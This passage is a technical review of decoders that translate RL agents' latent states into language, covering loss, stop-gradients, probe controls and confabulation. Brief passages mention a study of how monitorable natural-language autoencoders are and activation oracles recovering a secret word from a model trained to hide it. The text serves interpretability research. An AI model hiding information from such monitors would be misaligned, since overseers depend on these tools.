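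About 300 hand-annotated robot trajectories per task were enough to train the decoder. The language model already had general knowledge, such as what a handle is, and only had to learn which latent states go with the word. That knowledge also lets it invent plausible details. Wu and colleagues also tuned the original model on the same annotations, giving it camera images and the planned movement as text. It described the robot as gripping the edge of a bag of chips when the robot was holding the middle. The adapter also fits only one kind of agent. *Describe-Then-Act* (2026), which presents a similar system called DILLO, notes that each new policy architecture needs its own alignment.

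### The loss and teacher forcing

All four designs can learn from the same loss, the token-level cross-entropy. For $N$ pairs, with $y_{i,n}$ the $n$th word of annotation $y_i$, it is

$$L(\psi) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{n} \log p_\psi(y_{i,n} \mid y_{i,<n}, s_i)$$

A classifier is the special case in which every annotation is one word long. A question decoder conditions on the question as well as $s_i$.

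The term $y_{i,<n}$ stands for the earlier words of the annotation, rather than words the decoder predicted. Using the annotation's words as input in this way is called teacher forcing. It lets a transformer process all the words of a sentence at once during training, and it keeps an early mistake from affecting later predictions in the same example. After training there is no annotation, so the decoder continues from its own output.

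Suppose a decoder reads $s_3$ and the annotation is "the red key is behind me". It gives the six words probabilities of 1, 0.5, 0.98, 1, 0.6 and 1. The 0.5 for "red" reflects the fact that the narrator could equally have begun with "the closed blue door". The loss is

$$-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.98 - \ln 0.6 \approx 0.69 + 0.02 + 0.51 = 1.22$$

or 0.20 per word, which corresponds to a typical probability of 82%. Yet the decoder gave only 60% to "behind", the one word that locates the key. Most words in a template are easy to predict, so researchers should report the loss on the informative ones separately.

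Teacher forcing also makes long sentences look easier than they are, because the decoder is given the correct earlier words. In "I picked up the key and opened the door", the word "key" makes "door" easier to predict. A decoder that generates its own words and wrongly begins with "I picked up the ball" may continue with whatever usually followed "ball" in the annotations, so one early error can lead to a coherent but false description. A fair test has to use sentences that the decoder generates on its own.

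### What the loss converges to

Let $P(y \mid s)$ be the distribution of annotations that accompany the latent state $s$ in the training data. With enough data, the loss approaches its expected value:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\psi(Y \mid S)\big] = \mathbb{E}_S\Big[-\sum_y P(y \mid S)\, \log p_\psi(y \mid S)\Big]$$

Adding and subtracting $\log P(y \mid S)$ inside the sum splits this into two parts:

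$$= H(Y \mid S) + \mathbb{E}_S\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid S)\,\|\,p_\psi(\cdot \mid S)\big)\Big]$$

The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid S)$ measures how uncertain the annotation remains when the latent state is known, and the decoder can't change it. The divergence is never negative, because the logarithm is concave:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_y P(y \mid s) \log \frac{p_\psi(y \mid s)}{P(y \mid s)} \le \log \sum_y p_\psi(y \mid s) \le 0$$

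It is zero only if the two distributions agree, so the loss is lowest when $p_\psi(y \mid s) = P(y \mid s)$. The example of the moved key relied on this result.

Real decoders only approximate this. A decoder with too little capacity learns the closest distribution it can express, while one with a lot of capacity can memorize its training sentences, because latent states are vectors of real numbers and rarely repeat exactly. The training loss then falls below $H(Y \mid S)$ while the loss on new episodes rises. Wu and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the version with the lowest loss on evaluation data.

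A decoder that reaches the optimum will use anything in the latent state that correlates with the labelled fact. Suppose 90% of the blue doors in the training layouts are locked, and the latent state encodes a door's colour but not its lock. The optimal decoder gives "locked" a probability of 0.9 for every blue door. On similar layouts it will be right 90% of the time, and the agent will seem to keep track of locks. If only half of the blue doors in new layouts are locked, the decoder's accuracy falls to 50%.

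The optimum also depends on the training data. For example, suppose the agent has never seen what is inside a closed box, and 80% of such boxes hold a key in one dataset, while 80% hold a ball in another. Given the same vector from the same agent, a decoder trained on the first dataset could output "the box contains a key", and one trained on the second could output "the box contains a ball".

The decoder can describe the environment correctly even when the agent acts on a mistake. Suppose an agent keeps bumping into glass doors because its policy responds to them as it does to open doorways. If its latent states still differ slightly between the two, a decoder trained on the narrator's true labels will pick up that difference and output "there is a glass door ahead" while the agent walks into the door. The sentence is the best guess about the environment given the latent state, not a report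 of what the agent believes, so the decoder hides the mistake from researchers who are looking for it.

A decoder trained on human annotations guesses what a person would have written. Wang, Yuan and colleagues warn in *Verbal Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* that a model trained on people's explanations learns to guess how people interpret a network rather than how the network works.

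### Keeping the decoder's gradient out of the agent

Training follows the gradient of the loss backwards through the network. If $\theta$ stands for the agent's parameters, the decoder's loss reaches them through the latent state:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s} \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta}$$

A stop-gradient, written $\mathrm{sg}$, passes the latent state forward unchanged but treats it as a constant in the backward pass, so that $\mathrm{sg}(s) = s$ and $\partial\, \mathrm{sg}(s) / \partial \theta = 0$. The decoder's parameters still receive their full gradient. MuDreamer (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) is a version of Dreamer that learns its latent states by predicting quantities such as rewards and the agent's past actions, instead of by reconstructing images. Its image decoder takes $\mathrm{sg}(s_t)$ as input, so people can see what the latent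 states contain without the decoder's training changing them.

Once the agent is trained and frozen, its latent states no longer change, so researchers can record them once and fit as many decoders as they like. A detached decoder instead trains behind a stop-gradient while the agent is still learning. The decoder's loss doesn't alter the agent, but the agent's own losses do, and a vector that meant "key behind" early in training may mean something else later. Recorded vectors therefore go out of date, so Barker and Leonetti store the observations and recompute the latent states for every batch. The training data also mix early, clumsy behaviour with later, skilled behaviour, and this mixture determines $P(y \mid s)$. Training a detached decoder does let researchers follow how information appears as the agent learns, as Das and colleagues did, but for claims about the final agent, it is safer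 to freeze it and fit a new decoder.

An agent can change even when its gradients are blocked. Batch normalization layers, such as the one in MuDreamer's representation network, typically keep running averages of the data that pass through them, and in training mode these averages change without any gradient. An agent with such layers therefore also has to run in inference mode to stay fixed.

Leaving out the stop-gradient can have a large effect. When Das and colleagues kept the decoder's gradient out of their agents, the decoder answered questions about an object's shape with 72% accuracy using the best agent's states. When they let the gradient into an agent, accuracy rose to 96%.

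A more detailed test comes from van der Meer, Pirotta and Bruni (2020), in *Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*. Their BabyAI agents followed instructions such as "go to the green ball before go to the green box". A linear classifier read the agent's LSTM state at each step and predicted which object was the current target. They added its loss to the agent's own, with no stop-gradient:

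$$L = L_{\text{agent}} + \beta L_{\text{classifier}}$$

To test whether training with the classifier had changed the hidden states, they recorded the states of finished agents trained with and without it, then fitted a new, identical classifier to each set. The new classifier was more accurate on the states of agents trained with the original classifier, because the added loss had reorganized those states so that the target was easier to read.

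Behaviour changed too, though less consistently. On three of the four training levels, both kinds of agent did about equally well. On the level with repeat visits ("go to the red ball twice"), the classifier-trained agents succeeded in 81% of episodes instead of 71%, and needed 36 steps on average instead of 50. Van der Meer and colleagues then gave one object a colour or type that the agents had never encountered. The success rates, without and with the classifier in training, were:

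| Level | New colour | New type | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets, "before" | 76% → 77% | 22% → 35% | 31% → 41% |
| Two targets, "before" or "after" | 67% → 68% | 12% → 25% | 14% → 40% |
| Two targets, repeat visits | 45% → 59% | 17% → 10% | 28% → 11% |
| Three targets | 48% → 54% | 7% → 24% | 13% → 33% |

Ten of the twelve averages went up and two went down. With standard deviations of 3 to 14 percentage points and as few as three training runs per agent, some of the differences may be noise. Still, the classifier affected the agents. On the harder levels, some agents that trained with it avoided the familiar object, apparently because its turn had not come, and then ran out of time without reaching the unfamiliar one. When the classifier made at most three predictions per episode, the hidden states changed less, but they still changed.

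A program computed the labels in this experiment from the instruction and the objects visited so far, so the label named the correct next object even if the agent set off towards a different one. The classifier's accuracy therefore measures how well it predicted which object the agent should visit next, which may not be the one it was heading for.

### Which latent states to read

In a Dreamer-type agent, the policy acts on both $h_t$ and $z_t$, so a decoder meant to show what information the policy has should read both. Training a separate decoder on each part can help locate that information. If the key's location can be decoded from $h_3$ but not from $z_3$, it comes from memory. Decoding it from $z_3$ would not prove that it comes from the image, because $z_3$ also depends on $h_3$.

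The decoder can read either the sample of $z_t$ that the policy received or the distribution it was drawn from. The choice matters because the distribution contains alternatives that the policy has no access to. Wu and colleagues feed their language model the mean of each distribution the world model predicts, which gives one description per plan but omits the uncertainty in those predictions.

A decoder can usually recover facts about a moment from a single latent state, but may need several to recover facts about change. In *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026), for example, the decoders for a robot navigation model recover depth, the layout of objects and free space from one predicted latent state, but use all four predicted states to recover the robot's own motion.

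Longer windows work well for describing events, but they can make the decoder overstate what the agent remembers. Suppose $s_2$ encodes "key on the left", but the agent loses this at the next step, so that $s_3$ contains only the turn to the right. The decoder can't locate the key from $s_3$ alone. If it also reads $s_2$, it can combine the two states and output "the red key is behind me", even though the agent no longer has that information when it chooses its next action.

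### How much capacity the decoder should have

In BabyAI, a key opens a locked door only if their colours match. Suppose the agent's latent state contains two numbers, one for the key's colour and one for the door's, each $+1$ for red and $-1$ for blue. The key fits when the numbers are equal. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right, but a network with one small hidden layer can get all four. A researcher who used only the linear classifier would conclude that the agent's state contains little information about whether the key fits. After using the network instead, the researcher might conclude that the agent had worked out that the key fits, when in fact the network made the comparison.

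If a latent state were just a copy of the latest image, a strong decoder would describe the scene very well, but it would be acting as an image captioner. Wang and colleagues built something close to this. Their decoder generated explanations of play in Ms. Pac-Man from game frames, using its own image network and 19,419 training examples, and it never read the agent's internal states. A similar network attached to a latent state that retains most of the image could depend just as little on anything the agent has computed.

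A decoder about as large as the policy network is a reasonable compromise for testing what information the policy could use. A linear decoder makes it easier to credit the agent, rather than the decoder, for what is decoded. But the policy is usually a network with several layers itself, and may well be able to use information that a linear classifier can't extract.

Giving the decoder more capacity doesn't help if the latent state lacks the information. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a world model to reconstruct pixels favours large areas such as backgrounds over small objects that matter for the task. Leaving out a key that covers a few pixels adds little to the reconstruction error, so the latent state may omit it. When Das and colleagues made their decoder deeper, accuracy improved up to 12 layers for their best agent, but no depth recovered the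 answers from an agent trained without a prediction loss.

It makes sense to fit decoders of several sizes to the same latent states and report all the results. If a linear classifier can recover a fact, the fact is easy to read from the latent states. If only a large network can recover it, the latent states contain enough information to infer the fact, but the decoder may be making that inference itself. When comparing two agents, researchers should use the same decoder and the same amount of data for both, so that any difference in accuracy reflects the latent states.

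## Checking that the text comes from the latent state and not from guesswork

Even in new rooms, a decoder can be right most of the time without using anything the agent has retained. It may give the most common answer, use a hint in the question, or read the fact from the latest image, since the latent state may contain much of that image. To tell these cases apart, researchers change the decoder's input and measure how much its score falls.

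The numbers in this example are invented. Every room contains one key, which is equally likely to be any of six colours. The decoder has to name the key's colour at every step, whether or not the key is in view.

| What the decoder receives | Correct | What a score near 90% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it always outputs the most common colour) | 17% | One colour dominates the test data |
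| The question without a latent state | 17% | The wording gives the answer away |
| A latent state from another episode | 17% | The decoder ignores the latent state |
| The current image alone | 55% | The task needs no memory |
| An untrained agent's latent state | 40% | The agent's training added nothing |
| The trained agent's latent state | 90% | |

### Usable information

Accuracy counts only the decoder's top answer and ignores its confidence. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes confidence into account. They define usable information as the drop in log loss when a predictor receives the input. Let $V$ be a class of decoders, $Z$ the latent state and $Y$ the colour. The lowest losses that any decoder in the class can reach, with and without the latent state, are

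$$H_V(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\,[-\log_2 f[Z](Y)], \qquad H_V(Y) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\,[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)]$$

and the usable information is the difference:

$$I_V(Z \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid Z)$$

Here $f[Z](Y)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the correct colour, and $\varnothing$ stands for a missing latent state. Without the latent state, the best decoder gives each colour a probability of one sixth, for a loss of $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits. If its loss in new rooms is 0.6 bits with the latent state, then about 1.98 bits are usable. Training rarely finds the best decoder in a class, so the true figure is probably a little higher.

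Two decoders with the same accuracy can differ a lot on this measure. A decoder that puts all its probability on the correct colour in 88% of steps, and spreads it equally over all six colours in the rest, is right 90% of the time and has a loss of 0.31 bits. A second decoder that always puts 90% on one colour and 2% on each of the others can also be right 90% of the time, but its loss is then 0.70 bits.

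Ordinary mutual information is the special case in which $V$ contains every possible function. It doesn't depend on how hard the information is to extract, as Alain and Bengio's lion photograph illustrated. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plans but contains almost no usable information for a reader who can't decrypt it. Usable information can also be calculated for the earlier example of a key that fits a door only if their colours match. If all four colour combinations are equally common, a linear classifier can use 0 bits about whether the key fits, while a network with one small hidden layer can use the full 1 bit.

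Every class must include decoders that ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. An estimate can still be negative if the decoder has overfitted and makes confident errors in new rooms. Xu and colleagues also proved a bound on the estimate's error. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and is larger for richer classes. It assumes independent examples, so a thousand steps from one episode count for much less than a thousand episodes.

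### Removing or swapping the latent state

In the example, always naming the same colour gives 17% accuracy, but real labels are rarely so balanced. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to navigate houses using only a sense of their own movement. A linear classifier could tell from an agent's memory, with 98% accuracy, whether the last action had caused a collision. They compared this with 50% for random guessing, which is the right comparison only if about half of the tested actions ended in collisions. If 5% had, a classifier that always output "no collision" would have reached 95%.

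The question-only control, which Das and colleagues also ran, detects questions that give away their own answers, such as "what colour is the key that opens the red door?" Researchers have to train a new decoder for it, with a constant in place of the latent state. If they instead blank out the latent state given to a trained decoder, the decoder receives an input unlike any in its training, so a low score proves little.

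Shuffling, by contrast, uses the finished decoder. The question and the correct answer stay the same, but the latent state comes from a different episode, because one from a neighbouring step would be nearly identical to the original. The drop from 90% to 17% shows that the decoder's answers depend on which latent state it receives. It doesn't show whether the colour was in the agent's memory or only in its current view.

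With log loss, shuffled states give a misleading baseline. A decoder that puts 90% on one colour and 2% on each of the others has an average loss of about 4.7 bits on shuffled states, far worse than guessing, because it usually puts only 2% on the correct colour. Usable information is measured against the best guess without a latent state, so subtracting the decoder's normal loss from 4.7 would greatly overstate it.

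A stricter version swaps latent states between two episodes that differ only in the colour of the key. Only the colour in the decoder's sentence should then change. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test for descriptions of activations, the internal vectors of language models. The test takes two closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A second language model is asked who lent the book in one of the texts, and it sees only a description of an activation. It should assign a higher probability to the right answer when the description comes from that text than when it comes from the other. If both descriptions say only that someone lent a book, the difference is zero.

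### The current image and the agent's training

The decoder that received only the current image scored 55%. This is the expected score if the key is in view in 46% of steps and the decoder guesses in the others, with a one-in-six chance of being right, since $0.46 + 0.54/6 = 0.55$. If the decoder with the latent state is also always right when the key is in view, it must be right in 81% of the remaining steps to reach 90% overall. The evidence for memory is the difference between this 81% and the 17% expected from guessing. The overall gap of 35 points understates that difference because it includes the steps where the key is in view.

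Comparing the two scores by subtraction can even give the wrong sign. Imagine a latent state that stores the key's colour only while the key is out of view. Alone it gives a score of 52%, which is less than the image's 55%, although it contains exactly what the image lacks. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) solve this problem by giving the baseline to both decoders. One receives the image and the latent state, the other the image and a vector of zeros. They would score 90% and 55%. In terms of usable information, with $B$ for the image:

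$$I_V(Z \to Y \mid B) = H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B, Z)$$

The loss with the image alone is $0.54 \times 2.58 \approx 1.40$ bits. If the loss with both inputs is 0.6 bits, the latent state adds about 0.8 bits to the 1.2 that the image already provides. Hewitt and colleagues used the method on RoBERTa, a language model, to look for information about words' parts of speech. With subtraction, this information had seemed to fade in the later layers. When they conditioned on the word itself, they found that only the part the word already reveals fades, while the part that depends on context persists into deeper layers.

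The baseline can also be built from simple records of the agent's interaction. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, studied language-model agents whose interaction history grows until it needs compressing. Their probes read the model's hidden state just before each action and predicted whether the agent needed to compress its history or recall something from it. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. For compression, the hidden state reached 0.831, while simple records such as the length of the history, the number of turns and the type of tool reached 0.758. For recall, the hidden state reached 0.765 and the simple records 0.549. Most of the compression signal was therefore available without looking inside the model,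 but most of the recall signal was not.

An untrained agent has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. Like the untrained network that Alain and Bengio probed, it can score above chance, and its latent state can contain traces of earlier images. In the example, its latent states give 40%, so training accounts for the other 50 points. Some of that gain may come from retaining more information and some from storing it in a form that is easier to read. For a fair comparison, the untrained agent has to process the same images and actions as the trained one, because it would see different images if it chose its own actions.

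For comparison, Wijmans and colleagues moved an untrained agent along the trained agent's path. They then trained a network to draw a floor plan of the free space near the path from each agent's final memory. Each plan's score was the overlap between the drawn and true free space, divided by the area covered by either or both. The average was 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for the untrained one. The trained agent's memory therefore improved the plans, but it did not supply everything in them. When the agent had followed one wall, the network drew a second wall parallel to it, presumably because it had learned that houses have corridors. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge is needed to predict places the agent has not visited.

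In another test, a second agent received the first agent's final memory and had to make the same trip. Its routes were 13 points more efficient with the trained agent's memory than with an untrained agent's memory or all zeros. The untrained agent's memory was no better than zeros, so the architecture alone contributed nothing in this test.

### Control tasks with random labels

A decoder with enough capacity can also learn arbitrary associations. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A word kept its random label wherever it occurred, so the probe could succeed only by recognizing the word and memorizing the label. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task:

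| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes do equally well on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is therefore weak evidence that the representation organizes words by part of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of the probe's ability to fit random labels, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real ones. Dropout, the most popular way to limit probes at the time, did not reliably help.

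In the key example, researchers could assign a random colour to each combination of the agent's cell and heading, and train the decoder to name it. A high score would mean that the decoder can read the agent's position and look up a memorized answer. It could then do the same for a real property, such as the key's colour, if keys of one colour tend to lie in the same corner. The combinations have to recur in the test data, because if every recorded state had its own random label, nothing learned in training would apply to new states and any decoder would score at chance.

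*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats low selectivity as inconclusive, since a probe that could have memorized its answers may not have done so. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task itself differs too much from real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it is always one or the other, so the best possible model is a pure memorizer.

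Control-task results are especially hard to interpret for decoders built on pretrained language models. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that uses the language model itself reached 74.48% on random labels. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper indicated the opposite. The random labels depend on the word's identity, which the representation encodes, so the score on the control task doesn't come from the probe alone.

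A single random assignment of labels can also be unusually easy or hard by chance, so it is better to repeat the control with several assignments. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses two kinds of randomized control and divides each comparison by the spread of that control's results, because the two controls differ more in spread than in average. A 5-point advantage over random labels means a lot if the control varies by 1 point between runs, but very little if it varies by 6.

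### Scoring facts instead of word overlap

When the output is a whole sentence, researchers need a way to decide whether it is right. A common choice is BLEU-4, a score from machine translation. It computes what fraction of the output's single words, pairs, triples and sequences of four also occur in the reference, and takes the geometric mean of the four fractions. Suppose the narrator wrote "the red key is behind me and the door is closed", and the decoder outputs the same sentence with "blue" instead of "red". One changed word affects one single word, two pairs, two triples and two sequences of four:

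$$\left(\tfrac{10}{11} \cdot \tfrac{8}{10} \cdot \tfrac{7}{9} \cdot \tfrac{6}{8}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.81$$

The output scores 0.81 out of 1 although the colour is wrong. "Behind me is the red key and the door is closed" is true and means the same as the reference, but it scores only 0.53 because the words are in a different order. A decoder that learned the narrator's template and guessed every colour would therefore get a good score.

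A score based on finding the right latent state has a similar weakness. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a system in which one network describes a language model's activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. The paper used the second network to judge which of several descriptions best fitted an activation. This network ranked the correct description above those of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent version of the correct description with one false claim, it ranked the correct one higher only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), compared with 50% by chance. Training had not required the descriptions to rule out close alternatives.

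Each fact should be scored separately, with the kind of script that checks generated annotations against the simulator's records. Each should have its own accuracy, guessing rate and, if possible, usable information. If a decoder gets 99% of door states right but only 20% of key colours, an average would hide how badly it does on key colours. Omitted facts should be counted separately, since otherwise the decoder can improve its score by leaving facts out.

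The decoder's probabilities also need to be checked for calibration, meaning that statements it gives a probability of 80% should be true 80% of the time. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to obtain such probabilities from activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles had to recover a secret word from a model that had learned to hide it. When the possible answers could be listed in advance, the best method was to have the oracle score each one directly. For free text, the best method was to sample twenty answers and measure how often they agreed, which took only five labelled words to tune. Colours and door states are easy to list, so a decoder for a grid world can score all six colours instead of naming just one.

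Calibrated probabilities also let a decoder output "unknown" when no answer is probable enough. The decoder that is certain in 88% of steps could output "unknown" in the rest and never be wrong. This wouldn't help the decoder that always puts 90% on a single colour, because its top probability is the same whether it is right or wrong. Researchers should report both how often a decoder answers and how accurate those answers are, since a decoder can be accurate by answering only the easiest 5% of questions.

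### Fluent inventions by pretrained decoders

The general knowledge of a pretrained language model can also produce correct guesses. If a latent state encodes only that the agent is in a kitchen, a decoder built on such a model may output "there is a knife in the drawer" and often be right. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much this matters when the system under study is itself a language model. They first repeated a benchmark from earlier work, with questions such as which currency a country uses. A decoder trained to read Llama's activations was right 64% of the time, and so was the same kind of language model given only the question and the text that Llama had read. When the model under study was Ministral, the language model given only the text was right 68% of the time and the decoder 61%. The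 benchmark therefore could not show that a decoder had learned anything from the activations.

Li and colleagues then built a test that requires the activations. They trained the model under study on biographies of invented people, which the decoder had never encountered. In one version, the details fitted the names, so a person's country could be guessed from their name. The trained decoder named the right country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when they shuffled the details between people, and the decoder got nothing right when the details were themselves made up. It had mostly been answering from its own associations with the names.

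In the opposite experiment, the decoder was trained on the biographies but the model under study was not. The decoder named the favourite food correctly 45% of the time, although the model under study had never learned it. Some of those correct answers could be guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) reply in *Activation Oracles* that broader training helps. They trained oracles on about a million examples from several kinds of task and tested them on their own version of the shuffled biographies. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained oracle to about 14%, and it reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Most values belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so guessing would be right roughly 3% to 5% of the time. The oracles therefore got some information from the activations, but most of their answers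 were still wrong. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when their confidence is low, because their training did not teach them to express uncertainty. They add that the biographical knowledge was fragile, since the models that had learned it were over 80% accurate on open questions but close to chance on yes-or-no versions.

This criticism applies only partly to agents. Li and colleagues regard a description of the input text as uninformative, since anyone can read the text. But researchers studying an agent's memory often want to recover its past inputs. For example, "The red key is behind me" describes an earlier image, and researchers want to know whether the agent still has that information. A decoder that receives all the past images and actions therefore provides an upper bound on the latent-state decoder's accuracy, rather than a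 rival explanation for it. If it reaches 98% and the latent-state decoder reaches 90%, the difference is a rough measure of what the agent has lost or stored in a form that is hard to read.

The decoder's own knowledge is a problem here too. The equivalent of shuffling the biographies is to put objects where they don't belong, such as a knife in the bathtub, and test the decoder on those scenes. If its accuracy drops sharply, it had been guessing from where objects usually are.

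A description can get the gist right and still invent details. Lek and colleagues split the output of four publicly released systems of the kind Denamganaï tested into single claims. In each system, more than 75% of the claims had no support in the text the model had read, or contradicted it. But a second language model could use these descriptions to answer questions about topic, sentiment and grammar with 79% to 86% accuracy. For example, one text gave a singer's stage name and real name. The description was right that the text was about someone's real name, but it gave several wrong names. In their own training runs, Lek and colleagues found that descriptions became less truthful as they became more useful. The training rewarded text that helped to rebuild the activation, which even a false name can do.

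A decoder trained on a narrator's sentences is penalized for every false detail, so it should invent less. This penalty is less effective for a large language model that has learned from only a few hundred labelled episodes. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that scores on all their tests improved early in training, but longer training could make some worse. Using the accuracy of individual facts to decide when to stop training is therefore safer than using the training loss.

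Another precaution is to separate reading the latent state from putting it into words. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) first reconstruct the source text from the activation, then have a separate, frozen model answer questions about the reconstruction. This recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and 9.3 points more of the details than the strongest alternative, and it leaves an intermediate text that people can inspect. For an agent, the intermediate step could be a list of the narrator's fields, which a program can check before a language model turns them into sentences.

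### When a decoder's score falls later

A decoder that passed all these checks can still fail when the agent is trained further or enters unfamiliar situations. Its score may fall because the latent state no longer contains the information, or because the agent now encodes it differently. Suppose a number in the latent state is $+1$ for a red key and $-1$ for a blue one, and further training reverses the signs. The old decoder would then always name the wrong color, even though the latent state still contains the information and a decoder fitted to the new states would recover it.

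In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) had to separate these two explanations. Their agent steers a simulated drone past other aircraft and uses a recurrent network to store what it has observed. In some flights, a supervisor takes over for 10 or 20 steps and then returns control. During the takeover, the network keeps updating its latent state from the results of manoeuvres the agent did not choose. They ran each scenario with and without the interruption. They trained linear probes on uninterrupted flights from 250 scenarios to predict quantities such as the drone's position and the distance to other aircraft, and tested them on 250 different scenarios.

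A lower score on the interrupted flights could mean only that the probes no longer fitted. Conrad and colleagues therefore used two further measures. One subtracts the extra error from applying the old probes to the interrupted flights. The other avoids the mismatch by fitting new probes to those flights and comparing each set on its own data. The corrected gaps were mostly positive, so less information was linearly readable after an interruption. The gaps were largest for the agent's next action and for facts about the past. They were smaller for facts about the present, probably because new observations soon restored that information.

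Conrad and colleagues caution that some of the missing information may still be in the latent state, because the refitted probes were also linear, and they suggest trying nonlinear ones. Refitting also requires new labels, which a robot outside the simulator usually doesn't have. A text decoder that no longer fits the latent states will often still produce fluent sentences. The baselines also have to be recomputed. If interrupted drones tend to end up near the edge of the airspace, their position becomes easier to guess, and a refitted probe could score higher even though the latent state contains less information.

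## What decoders have recovered from frozen agents

Few published experiments combine a frozen agent, a decoder that answers in words and a baseline for guessing. The study by Das and colleagues is probably the most complete, because it used the same decoder and questions for several agents that learned in different ways. Other studies have recovered grid layouts, the vocabulary of Go and chess commentary, but in each, one of those three elements was missing or weaker.

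### Nine kinds of question about a room

Each episode took place in a simulated 3D, L-shaped room with 2 to 20 objects placed at random. The objects came in 50 types, which the paper calls shapes, and 10 colours, so a room might contain a pink teddy and a yellow bathtub. The agent saw small images from its own viewpoint and had 30 seconds, or 900 steps, to explore. It earned a reward of 1 the first time it reached each object, and after reaching them all, it could earn the same rewards again. This encouraged the agent to explore the room, but the reward didn't depend on what any object was.

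Three agents shared the same recurrent core, an LSTM. The plain agent learned from reward alone. The other two also had a simulation network, which started from the agent's latent state and ran up to 16 steps ahead with only the agent's actions as input. In the contrastive agent, the simulated state was trained to distinguish the real future image from images of other moments. In the third agent, SimCore, a generative model was trained to predict the future image pixel by pixel from the simulated state. Each loss shaped its agent's latent states, while a stop-gradient prevented the question decoder's loss from affecting them.

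For comparison, one further agent received blank images, so its decoder had to answer from the question alone. Another had no stop-gradient and learned to explore and to answer at the same time. The decoders' accuracy at the last step of an episode, in per cent, was:

| Question about | Question only | Plain LSTM | Contrastive | SimCore | No stop-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the green object | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
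| Colour of the chair | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Whether there is a cushion | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| Number of chairs | 24 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 45 |
| Number of blue objects | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| Shape of the red object near the bed | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 |
| Colour of the chair near the table | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |
| All nine types | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |

The last row also covers two types of question that compare numbers, such as whether there are as many tables as chairs. Accuracy on these was 49% and 70% with the question alone, and only 56% and 73% with SimCore's latent states. Questions that are easy to guess reduce the average gap between SimCore and the question alone. That gap is 31 points overall but 68 points for shapes, so the average understates how much SimCore's latent states contain about single objects.

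Every agent counted poorly. An agent can learn an object's colour from one good view, but to count chairs it has to combine views from different moments without counting the same chair twice. SimCore counted no better than the contrastive agent, and even the agent that trained on the answers reached only 45%. The plain agent's counts were still 10 to 14 points better than guessing, although its states contained no readable colours or shapes. This may be because every agent received its previous reward as an input. The number of rewards roughly indicates how many objects the room contains, and a fuller room probably contains more blue ones.

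The agent without a stop-gradient was meant as an upper bound, but it scored 60% on whether an object was present, below SimCore's 72% and slightly below a baseline given only the question. Das and colleagues suggest that learning nine kinds of answer and the exploration task together may have involved trade-offs.

In the depth test, SimCore's accuracy peaked at 12 layers, while the plain agent's stayed at chance. The paper uses "layers" to mean repeated steps of one LSTM, all with the same weights. A 12-step decoder can therefore do more computation than a one-step decoder, but it has no more parameters in which to memorize answers.

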